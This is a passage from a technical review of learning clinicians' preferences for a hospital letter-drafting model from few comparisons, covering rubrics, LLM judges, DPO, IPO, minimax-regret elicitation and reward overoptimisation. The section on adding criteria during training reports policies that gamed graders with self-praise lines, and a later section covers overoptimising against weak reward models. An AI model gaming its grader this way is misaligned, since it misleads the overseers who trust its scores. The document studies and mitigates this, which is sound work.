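Selecting criteria can overfit, just as fitting weights can. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, built lists of up to 30 principles by repeatedly adding the one that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. The vote was right on 69.5% of those pairs but only 60.7% of new ones. The hospital therefore needs its 100 held-out comparisons here as much as it did for the reward model.

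People may also write better criteria than models do. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Across seven judges, accuracy was 39–57% with no criteria, 47–60% with criteria the judge wrote for itself, and 73–85% with the human-written criteria. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with just two human-written criteria per prompt. Human evaluators also did better with human-written criteria, scoring 92% on a sample of 100 pairs, compared with 61% using model-written ones.

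Because the pairs were chosen to fool judges, the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary letters. The judges also wrote their criteria from the prompt alone, without any comparisons to learn from. An earlier version of Xie's method scored 56.8%, but Zhang and colleagues list it as a prompted pipeline, so that figure isn't a fair test of criteria learned from pairs. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written criteria captured some of the general intent of experts' criteria but missed the clinically grounded detail. The model's criteria came closer to the experts' when it was shown expert criteria for similar questions.

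The hospital could start by asking a few clinicians to write down what a good letter needs. An hour of writing takes as long as six comparisons. The hospital could then use the 400 existing comparisons to check which criteria predict real choices and where the list is missing something.

### Adding criteria during training

A list written before training can't anticipate everything a policy will learn to do. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, mention policies that learned to praise their own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the grader. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria as training proceeds:

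1. Each prompt starts with human-written criteria and a weight for each.
2. At every training step, the system draws responses from the current policy and from an earlier version of it.
3. A language model compares eight pairs of old and new responses, lists differences that the existing criteria miss, and turns them into new weighted criteria.
4. After removing duplicates, the system scores the responses on the old and new criteria together and updates the policy.

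The score is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a letter earns 5 for naming the next appointment and 3 for plain wording, and loses 4 for self-praise. A plainly worded letter that names the appointment scores 1. If it also contains self-praise, it scores (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5. Without the self-praise criterion, both letters would score 1, so training the policy on this score would not discourage self-praise.

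Rezaei and colleagues prove that, if true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, the error in the direction of each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Leaving out a criterion with a small weight therefore does little harm.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. With fixed, human-written criteria, its win rate on AlpacaEval was 46.4%. Adding criteria during training raised this to 55.0%. Writing new criteria from single responses instead of pairs gave only 48.1%, so the comparisons seem to help. But much of the gain came from longer answers. With AlpacaEval's correction for length, adding criteria raised the win rate only from 28.0% to 30.4%.

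A language model makes all of these comparisons, so, like AI-labelled pairs, they add no information about the people concerned. The hospital's clinicians could make the comparisons themselves. A few dozen comparisons of the old drafter's letters with the new one's, each explained in a sentence, would show what the new drafter has learned to exploit.

### How reliably judges apply criteria

Even with a perfect list, the judge still has to interpret each criterion and resolve conflicts between them. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to a language model and to a simple majority vote, in which each principle counts as one vote. The two agreed on 73% of pairs. Rewriting vague principles raised this to 78% and brought the vote's accuracy on new pairs to 64.6%, about level with the language model's 65.5%. The hospital could also compare its judge with a majority vote. If the vote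 is much less accurate, the judge's accuracy probably depends partly on its own preferences as well as the written criteria.

Changing the judge also changes what the criteria mean. When two language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72–73% of the time, while repeated runs of one model agreed 80.5% of the time. A team that upgrades its judge should therefore test the criteria again.

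Judges are more reliable when each question is narrow and factual. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared 18 models' verdicts with human verdicts on whether an output met a single criterion. They report balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that weren't. The top scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding tasks, close to the human reference scores of 94.5% and 90.5%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% on the reports, barely better than guessing.

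Those figures are favourable to the judges because the researchers first removed criteria that called for subjective preferences. Accuracy was lower in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where three language models gave the right verdict on only 76–79% of criteria in a chemistry dataset. Judging the criteria one at a time or all together made little difference. Even a judge that is right 95% of the time on each of ten criteria gets all ten right for only 60% of letters, if its errors are independent.

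Repeating the question won't catch most of these errors, because a judge can be consistently wrong. GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs in *Rubricon* (2026). How a team gets the verdict from the model can matter more. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on science questions, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. (This is a different Xie from the one who learned criteria from 70 pairs.) The model's written verdicts scored 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, while a linear classifier trained on its internal features scored 0.84. The researchers also checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on a separate general dataset and agreed with about 91% of them, by weight. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, which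 are central to a good patient letter.

Judges also let other strengths outweigh requirements that should be absolute. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, the criteria demanded a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one response lacked this code, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. The hospital's judge could similarly choose a warm, clear letter that gives the wrong dose, so a separate check should reject such letters before the judge compares the rest. For softer criteria, two clinicians could mark the same 50 letters, and the team could rewrite any criterion on which the judge disagrees with them more often than they disagree with each other.

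## Training a policy directly on a few comparisons

So far the hospital has used its comparisons to build something that judges letters, either a fitted model or a list of criteria. The team could instead train the drafter on the comparisons themselves, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO). This removes a training stage, but there is little evidence that it reduces the number of human comparisons needed, and it can need more when the dataset is small.

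### How DPO replaces the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective, the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π₀. They then remove the score in four steps:

1. As before, the best policy for any score r is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.
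2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. This matters because calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible letter.
4. Putting what remains into the logistic loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy.

For a preferred letter A and a rejected letter B, that loss is

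−ln σ(β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B)))

where σ is the logistic function. A letter's score is now β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference did. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the drafter 148 times more likely to write A and 148 times less likely to write B. The log-ratios are +5 and −5, so the score gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, which implies that clinicians choose A 73% of the time. Over a 200-token letter, a factor of 148 amounts to making each token only about 2.5% more probable. The team can calculate these gaps for its 100 held-out pairs and measure the policy's accuracy as it would for any reward model.

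Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. Like reward modelling, DPO therefore fits preferences over every letter the drafter could write, and the earlier limits on what can be learned from 400 answers still apply.

The original DPO experiments used large datasets, including one of 170,000 conversations for dialogue, so they don't show how DPO behaves with 400 comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. DPO also won more often on news articles, 36% to 26%, even though reinforcement learning had used extra unlabelled prompts that might have helped it on new kinds of text.

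### What happens when each pair has one label

Only one clinician judged each of the hospital's pairs, so the observed preference rate for every pair is 0% or 100%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is dangerous for DPO.

Suppose 80% of clinicians would choose letter A over letter B, so the correct score gap is ln 4, or about 1.4 points. The team asks one clinician, who chooses A. The loss is then 0.31 at a gap of 1 point, 0.049 at 3 points and 0.0025 at 6 points. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. As the gap grows, the probability of B relative to A shrinks towards zero.

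The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but it becomes ineffective. If β is ten times larger, the policy needs only a tenth of the change in its log-probabilities to produce the same score gap, so it drifts from the reference policy more slowly but still without limit. A few extra labels may not help either, since three clinicians who each had an 80% chance of choosing A would all agree 52% of the time.

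The problem affects half the hospital's drafts. If each draft appears in only one pair, 400 of the 800 have never won, and a fully minimised loss would make every one of them vanishingly unlikely compared with its partner. (In a real network, similar letters share parameters, so conflicting labels restrain one another. But a network with billions of parameters can usually fit 400 labels almost perfectly.)

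A reward model uses the same logistic loss and could in principle produce infinite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is safer in practice because developers penalise large scores, which leaves the model somewhat underfitted. The scores then stay finite, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. A team using DPO can get a similar effect by ending training early, but it has to decide when to stop.

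### Limiting the gap with IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from the same paper, gives the gap a target. It replaces the logistic loss with

(ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B)) − 1/(2τ))²

where τ does the job that β does in DPO. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5 nats. Once the odds of A against B have risen by a factor of e⁵, or 148, any further increase makes the loss worse. A clinician's mis-click therefore has a limited effect.

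If two letters are equally likely under the reference policy and everyone prefers letter A, IPO gives A a probability of 51% when τ is 10, 62% when it is 1, and 99.3% when it is 0.1. DPO pushes the probability toward 100% in all three cases. In a simulation with three options and one comparison for each pair, DPO always converged on the option that had won both its comparisons, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong. These toy problems didn't involve a language model, and they illustrate the mechanism better than they predict how well IPO would work on letters.

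*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference policy's own ranking. If the drafter was originally e⁸ times more likely to write B than the preferred A, a perfect fit with a 5-nat target still leaves B about 20 times more likely. A lower τ would fix that pair but loosen the limit on all the others.

IPO also limits only the ratio between the two letters' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this doesn't keep each probability close to its reference value. If A's log-probability falls by 20 nats and B's by 25, the gap is exactly 5 and the loss is zero, though both letters have become far less likely. The lost probability goes to other letters, possibly ones that nobody has compared. DPO has the same weakness, because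 its loss also depends only on the gap.

### Which method needs fewer comparisons

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods mathematically. They measure how much true reward each resulting policy loses compared with the best possible one. Apart from constants, coverage and the cost of staying near the reference policy, the loss is of order

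- √(d_R/n) for reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning
- d_P/(βn) for DPO

where n is the number of comparisons, d_R is the number of weights in the reward model and d_P is the number in the policy. The table gives both values for β = 0.1, assuming the two models have the same number of weights.

| Weights | Comparisons | Reward modelling | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
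| 10 | 6,400 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 3.2 | 102 |
| 4,096 | 6,400 | 0.8 | 6.4 |

Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so a value above 1 guarantees nothing. The useful result is that reward modelling is ahead when comparisons are scarce and DPO overtakes it as their number grows. At this β, the two formulas cross at about 1,000 comparisons for ten weights and about 410,000 for 4,096 weights, but the unknown constants could move both crossing points a long way.

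DPO can narrow the gap with reward modelling by using a larger β when data are scarce. With the best β, which is of order √(d_P/n), its loss has the same square-root form as reward modelling's. The two then differ only in the number of weights, and a policy that writes letters will probably need more weights than a model that only scores them.

The results assume answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model, a finite set of outputs, scores that are linear in known features, policies of a matching form and perfect optimisation. The DPO bound also requires n to be large enough given the coverage of the data. DPO compares more favourably if the true reward isn't linear, because the reward model then has an error that more data can't remove, whereas DPO can shrink the corresponding error by lowering β as comparisons accumulate.

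*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why DPO would need more data than training a reward model, even when the policy and the reward model have the same number of weights. A reward model only has to score finished letters, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so it must also learn how promising each opening is. That depends on how the reference policy would usually continue the letter. Clinicians may care about only a few features of the finished letter, but the value of an opening can depend on thousands of features.

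They prove this for a task with two-token outputs, in which the reward depends on k of the d features of the first token. As in the earlier result on sparse preferences, reward modelling can reduce the squared error in the score gaps to order k ln(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With ten relevant features out of 4,096, d/n is 49 times k ln(d)/n. But the lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least of order d², or about 17 million comparisons for 4,096 features. The reward-model result also requires the impractical search through sets of features, and the lasso's guarantee, of order √(k ln(d)/n), is no better than d/n once n reaches d². The theorem therefore shows that DPO has a disadvantage on this task, but not how large it is at 400 comparisons.

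Their experiment is closer to the hospital's situation. They trained GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with DPO and once as a reward model. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model was better than DPO's implicit reward at judging responses, both for overall quality and for safety. This agrees with the theory, but GPT-2 is a very old model, and better judgement doesn't guarantee a better policy.

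Shi and colleagues also found that DPO produced the better policy when they froze most of the reward model, so that it could no longer represent the true preferences. A hospital that fits a small scoring head to frozen embeddings could face the same limitation if it had plenty of data. With 400 comparisons, the shortage of data is probably the bigger concern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise recommends considering an explicit reward model when it is important to use comparisons efficiently.

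### One hundred human comparisons of robot movements

The best results with very few human comparisons come from experiments on simulated robots. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea behind DPO to sequences of actions. It assumes that people judge a clip by how close each action is to what an ideal policy would do. The logarithm of the policy's probability for each action can then replace the score, so fitting the comparisons trains the policy directly. DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action from the same starting point.

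Tests of the method used 100 or 500 human comparisons of recorded movements. Both rival methods in the table learn a reward model first. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Robot and recordings | Human comparisons | Contrastive preference learning | Reward model with offline RL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, includes expert movements | 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
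| Hopper, includes expert movements | 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Walker, from a policy still in training | 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, from a policy still in training | 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

The new method clearly won on the second row and clearly lost on the third. The researchers suspect that whoever labelled the third dataset followed a fixed rule that didn't match the researchers' assumption about how people judge clips.

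However, Hejna and colleagues still needed a preference model, even though they skipped the reward model. They used the 100 human answers to fit a model that predicts which of two whole clips a person would prefer. They then used its predictions to label many more pairs from the recordings, and trained the policy on those.

The hospital could copy this two-step approach by fitting a scoring head to its 400 comparisons, using the head to label new pairs of drafts, and training the drafter on those pairs with DPO. If the head gives letter A a 73% chance of winning, the team can train on that probability instead of labeling A the winner. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 1 point, so training doesn't keep widening the gap as it does with single labels. The new labels would still repeat the head's mistakes.

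Hejna and colleagues also try to stop probability from moving to outputs nobody compared. With few comparisons, many policies fit the data equally well, and some strongly favour actions that never appeared in it. They therefore multiply the rejected clip's log-probabilities by a number below 1. With this change, the loss falls when the policy makes both clips more likely by the same amount, so training favours policies that stay near the recorded behaviour.

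### A few hundred pairs for a language model

Published work with a few hundred expert comparisons tends to use them in the last step of training. *Eeyore* (2025) trained a chatbot to simulate people with depression. After a round of DPO on comparisons labelled by a model, ten mental health professionals talked to the chatbot and compared its replies. They made 317 judgements, and the researchers kept 250 for a final round of DPO. The experts preferred one reply in 82% of the judgements and found both equally good in 16%. Those figures describe the chatbot before the final round, so they don't measure what the 250 comparisons added.

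An experiment with small models suggests that the gain from so few pairs can be tiny. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained models to continue sonnets, first on the original text and then with DPO on constructed pairs. The models scored about 42 out of 100 on overlap with the real sonnets, and DPO added 0.19 points with 97 pairs and 0.28 with 65. With 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts, performance collapsed. The researchers note that the model kept seeing the same prompts with slightly different rejected continuations. No person judged these pairs, but the result suggests that adding more rejected drafts for the same patients is a risky way to enlarge a small dataset.

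### Learning from a few finished letters

Clinicians could also write or choose a few good letters. Each letter provides far more information than a comparison, because it shows the tone, order, length and level of detail they want.

DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), turns such demonstrations into comparisons. It treats each demonstration as better than the model's own attempts and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The researchers gave it between one and seven texts by each author. The normalised win rate was 5 points higher with two texts than with one, 11.9 points higher with three and 15.4 points higher with seven. Three texts gave about three-quarters of the improvement over one text that seven did.

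If a letter takes 20 minutes to write, a clinician can write seven letters in the time it takes to make 14 comparisons. Writing letters is probably the better use of that time for learning one consultant's style. It is less suitable when clinicians can recognise a better letter than they would write themselves, or when the team wants a model that can rank two unfamiliar drafts.

Demonstrations also make badly controlled comparisons, because a clinician's letter and a machine's draft differ in many ways at once. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes this problem in models that write reports on medical images. Because expert comparisons are expensive, developers commonly treat the reference report as the preferred answer. The model then learns whatever difference is easiest to detect, so it gets better at telling the preferred report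 from the rejected one while its clinical accuracy stalls. The researchers instead take the model's own report and replace only the clinically wrong passages, so that the two versions share phrasing and differ only in medical content.

*Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) similarly built its pairs from 200 annotated clinical notes, matching each of the model's wrong answers with the correct annotation. The hospital could collect similar pairs during ordinary work by saving each draft with the version the clinician corrected and sent. Light corrections would be the most useful, since a complete rewrite would bring back all the differences in style.

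## Making one good decision without learning every preference

The methods so far are meant to predict clinicians' choices between many possible letters. Sometimes the hospital has only one decision to make, such as which template to adopt or which version of the drafter to use. It can then ignore any preference that wouldn't change the decision, so a few well-chosen questions may be enough.

### Finding the best without ranking the rest

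If clinicians never made mistakes, the team could find the best of 20 letters with 19 comparisons, because each comparison rules out one letter. Ranking all 20 would take at least 62 comparisons.

Mistakes raise both numbers. Suppose clinicians pick the better letter 82% of the time, the accuracy estimated earlier for the GDPval experts. In a knockout tournament of 20 letters, the best letter may have to win five matches. With one judgement per match, it would win all five only 37% of the time. With nine judgements per match and a majority vote, it would win at least 94% of the time. That takes 171 comparisons, fewer than the minimum of about 186 for a reliable full ranking.

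A tournament also treats all mistakes alike. If the best letter loses to one that is nearly as good, the hospital is hardly worse off. The team needs a letter that can't be much worse than the best.

### Regret over the preferences still possible

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, give a way to find such an option when a person has revealed only some of their preferences. They use three definitions:

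- The regret of an option is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of this one.
- Its maximum regret is the largest regret it could have under any utility function that fits the answers so far.
- The minimax-regret choice is the option with the smallest maximum regret.

If U is the set of utility functions still possible, the maximum regret of option x is

MR(x, U) = max [u(y) − u(x)], over every u in U and every available option y

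Suppose the hospital has three letter templates, with points for plain wording and for completeness. A has (10, 0), B has (0, 10) and C has (6, 6). A clinician gives plain wording a weight of w and completeness a weight of 1 − w, so A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w) and C is worth 6 whatever w is. The team doesn't know w, so it repeats three steps:

1. It works out each template's maximum regret over the values of w still possible.
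2. If the smallest maximum regret is a loss the team can accept, it adopts that template and stops.
3. Otherwise it asks the clinician to compare two templates, rules out every w that contradicts the answer, and returns to step 1.

The table shows the maximum regret of each template as the answers come in. The last row adds a fourth template, D, with (12, 1).

| What the team knows | A | B | C | D |
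|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so w is between 0 and 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | |
| The clinician prefers C to A, so w is below 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 4 | |
| The clinician also prefers C to B, so w is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| The same answers, with D available | 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Before any answers, C is the safest choice. The worst case for C is a clinician who cares only about plain wording, for whom A is 4 points better. The first answer rules out that clinician, and B becomes the safest choice. After the second answer, C is the best of the three for every remaining w, so the team can choose it without knowing whether the clinician cares more about plain wording or completeness. If the clinician had preferred A to C at the start, one answer would have been enough, because A is the best of the three whenever w is above 0.6.

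The choice of questions matters more when there are many weights. Boutilier and colleagues compared several strategies, using questions that set upper or lower limits on utilities. One strategy always halves the largest gap between those limits, and it has the best theoretical guarantees. Another focuses on the utilities that matter to the current recommendation. It worked much better in practice, because the first strategy includes questions about preferences that can't affect the decision.

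With a suitable model, a method can choose among an enormous number of options after asking few questions. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) searched for a person's preferred round trip through 300 cities, where each trip had seven costs. There are about 5 × 10⁶¹¹ such trips, but the method asked at most 25 questions. This was enough because a short list of parameters described how the person traded off the seven costs. The same parameters applied to every trip, so each answer that narrowed their possible values gave information about all the trips. The search is heuristic, so it doesn't guarantee the best trip.

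The hospital would need a similarly short list of attributes that its clinicians could weigh. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, note that people can meaningfully compare options on no more than five or six attributes at a time, so most of their questions are about a few attributes, with the others held fixed. They also need some questions about complete options to put the answers on one scale.

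### Average loss and worst-case loss

Maximum regret doesn't account for how likely each utility function is. The earlier paper *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a similar loop that uses expected loss instead. The method starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, fitted to other people's preferences, and updates it after every answer. It stops when the expected loss from the current recommendation falls below a threshold.

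They choose each question by its value of information, which is how much the answer should improve the decision on average. In the last row of the table, if every w between 0.4 and 0.6 is equally likely, adopting D would lose 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.58 for C. Asking the clinician to choose between C and D would remove D's loss, so the question is worth 0.08 points. If ten minutes of the clinician's time is worth more than that, the team should adopt D without asking.

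Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on choices about prenatal testing, using the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women. The decision model had 108 outcomes, with utilities from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Interviewers usually repeat this question with different odds until the person is indifferent, then move on to the next outcome. The new method limited the questions to odds that could change the recommended plan.

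With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the method needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04, but the largest was 0.28. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the largest loss to 0.087. The questions also tended to be far from the woman's point of indifference, and people answer such questions most reliably. The answers came from recorded utilities, so these results don't reflect the mistakes people make in live interviews.

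The loss of 0.28 shows the weakness of relying on an average. Boutilier and colleagues argue that a recommendation that is good on average is "cold comfort" to someone for whom it is far from optimal. They mention companies that used recommendation software for purchasing and wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they had missed. They also point out that a believable distribution over utilities to average over can be hard to obtain. The usual complaint about minimax regret is that it is too cautious, since it can reject a good option because of a utility function that hardly anyone has. For the hospital, the average seems reasonable when choosing a tone for routine letters, but the worst case deserves more weight when a bad choice could harm a patient.

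### When a new option appears

The clinician's two answers were enough to choose among the first three templates, but they don't settle whether a fourth, D, is better than C. D is worth 1 + 11w, so it beats C whenever w is above 5/11, or about 0.45, and the answers allow values of w on both sides of that. Adding D raises C's maximum regret from zero to 1.6, although the clinician's preferences haven't changed. D is now the safer choice, with a maximum regret of 0.6.

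Zilberstein and colleagues didn't use minimax regret for their heart-transplant survey because a regret bound for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another, whereas an accurate estimate of the weights does. The achievable transplant outcomes change with the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice, so they wanted weights they could reuse. If the hospital knew w to within 0.01, it could calculate D's value to within 0.11 points without asking anyone. Reaching that precision would take about six error-free questions instead of two.

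Zilberstein and colleagues show that, if the options include every possible mixture of attributes and everything is scaled to length 1, maximum regret equals half the square of the largest possible error in the weights. Guaranteeing low regret over every option is therefore as hard as learning the weights, and it becomes easier only when some options are left out.

Adding an option can also change which of the existing options is recommended. Suppose the team adds template E, with (0, 13), while w is still between 0.4 and 0.6. The maximum regrets are now 1.8 for C, 2.4 for D and 2.4 for E. The recommendation switches from D back to C, even though nobody has chosen E and C and D are unchanged. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this as a known objection to minimax regret. It is a good reason to ask another question when the leading options are close, rather than treat the lower maximum regret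 as decisive.

### When an answer is wrong

The proof that C was best among the first three templates relied on both answers being correct. If w is really 0.7, A is worth 7 and C is worth 6, but a clinician who follows the Bradley–Terry model would still choose C over A 27% of the time. After that wrong answer, the loop would rule out the true w and could report a maximum regret of zero for a template that is one point worse than the best.

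*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) criticises earlier minimax-regret methods for being unable to handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. Its method fits a utility function that may disagree with some answers, much as a reward model does. This copes better with mistakes but gives up the simple worst-case guarantee of minimax regret.

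A compromise is to assume, as Zilberstein and colleagues do, that a person may choose an option that is worse by up to some amount δ. If δ is 1 point in the template example, the two answers only show that w is between 0.3 and 0.7. C is still the safest of the first three templates, but its maximum regret is 1 instead of 0. The guarantee now covers small mistakes, but not a clinician clicking the wrong button on an easy choice. For a decision that matters, the team should repeat the one or two questions that settled it.

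Some mistakes show up as contradictions. If the clinician prefers A to C and also B to C, w would have to be both above 0.6 and below 0.4. Benabbou and colleagues describe an existing method that then discards the oldest answers until the rest are consistent. This lets the questioning continue, but a contradiction may also mean that the clinician cares about something that isn't in the model. The worst-case guarantee doesn't cover that case, so the team should ask the clinician why before deleting anything.

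### Choosing between whole policies

The options can be policies instead of letters. Suppose the hospital has two versions of its drafter and wants to keep the better one. It could give both versions the same notes and ask clinicians which letter they prefer. If one version's letters win 60% of the time, about 65 comparisons would identify that version with 95% reliability. The comparisons would take 11 hours of clinicians' time, and the team wouldn't have to fit a preference model. The result applies only to these two versions, so a third would need its own comparisons.

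When there are too many policies to test one by one, the team needs a model to suggest candidates. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study this problem for tasks with several steps. A trajectory is a complete record of what a policy did, such as a whole conversation. Their method starts from an existing set of comparisons and then repeats a short cycle:

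1. It draws two plausible versions of the rewards, and of how the task responds to actions, from those that fit the data.
2. It finds the best policy under each version and runs both policies once.
3. A person says which of the two trajectories is better.
4. It updates the range of plausible versions.

After the last comparison, the method returns the best policy under the most probable version. Agnihotri and colleagues measure success by simple regret, which is how much worse the final policy is than the best possible one. Simple regret doesn't count losses during learning, so the method can try doubtful policies. It still avoids policies that no plausible version favours, so people's time goes to comparing the leading candidates.

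Exact updating is usually impractical, so the method approximates it by refitting the model to randomly altered data. Each refit leaves out about 40% of the original comparisons and 25% of the new ones. In two small simulated tasks, the method had lower regret than two earlier algorithms, although one of them started without the initial data. Its regret was also lower when the initial dataset was larger and when the simulated rater was more consistent and better informed. In an image-generation test, the method achieved higher reward than one of the earlier algorithms, but it started from a public dataset of more than 500,000 comparisons.

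Their theoretical guarantee looks too optimistic about the initial data. Suppose a ten-step task has a million states, ten possible actions and at most 1 point per step. With 400 initial comparisons from a rater who errs 18% of the time, the formula gives a regret below 0.001 after a single new comparison. But those 400 pairs of trajectories could visit at most 8,000 of the million states. The formula doesn't account for how well the data covers the states, so the hospital can't use it to judge whether its 400 comparisons are a good enough start.

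Finding a new best policy after every answer would also be slow for a language model. The hospital could adapt the idea to use less computation by refitting its reward model twice, each time on a random part of the data. Each refit would score the same 16 drafts, and a clinician would compare the highest-scoring draft from each. If both refits score the same draft highest, no comparison is needed.

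### When to hand a case back to a person

By the same reasoning, the team should leave a choice to a clinician when the wrong letter could be much worse, not whenever it's unsure which letter is better. Suppose the 20 refitted models from the earlier test put the score gap between two letters anywhere from −0.2 to 0.3 points. The team can't be sure which letter is better, but if those scores are about right, choosing either one loses at most 0.3 points. If the gap runs from −4 to 5, the wrong choice could lose as much as 5 points, and a clinician should decide. The refits don't include every possible preference, so the largest loss they show is only an estimate of the maximum regret.

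Some cases should go to a clinician whatever the scores are:

- The letters differ in something the model has never seen compared, such as advice about driving.
- No utility function in the model fits the person's answers, even with a margin for error.
- The team has used up its questions and the maximum regret is still above the loss it can accept.
- One letter may contain a clinical error, which good wording can't make up for.

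Handing a case over helps only if the recipient judges it better. Zilberstein and colleagues used the linear model when its predicted gap was above 0.1 and otherwise asked a language model. This combination was right 74.6% to 77.7% of the time, depending on the language model, while the linear model alone was right 82.3% of the time. The language models were evidently worse than the linear model at the close cases. A clinician is a better fallback, but clinicians also disagree with one another.

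In the earlier test, the refits agreed on 45 of the 100 held-out pairs, and the original model was right on 36 of those. If a second clinician judged the other 55 and agreed with the first 71% of the time, the number of correct choices would rise from 68 to about 75. The judging would take about nine hours for every 100 pairs, and the gain would be smaller if clinicians also find those 55 pairs difficult. Sending clinicians only the pairs where the wrong choice could lose more than a point or so would save much of that time. The team can add the clinicians' verdicts to its fitting data, but not to its held-out set, because these pairs are not a random sample.

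## How far to optimise against a model fitted to little data

A rough reward model can still be useful if the team optimises against it only lightly. Picking the better of two draft letters relies only a little on the model's scores. Picking the best of 10,000, or training the drafter on those scores for a long time, tends to favour letters the model overrates. A model fitted to few comparisons overrates more letters, so the team should stop optimising against it sooner.

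### Rise, peak and fall

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022, using the gold reward model described earlier in place of human judges. As they optimised harder against a small reward model, its own score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
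- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N. The gain peaks at 1 point when d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about best-of-147. It falls back to zero at 16 nats. Halving β would double the peak gain and move the peak to 16 nats.

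More comparisons raised the peak and reduced overoptimisation, at least beyond the 2,000-comparison threshold. But α and β didn't follow a clear pattern as the dataset grew, so the hospital can't use the formulas to predict where its peak is.

Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error are involved, one of which is ordinary noise. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. A letter that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality. Such noise wastes some of the optimisation, but it never makes true quality fall.

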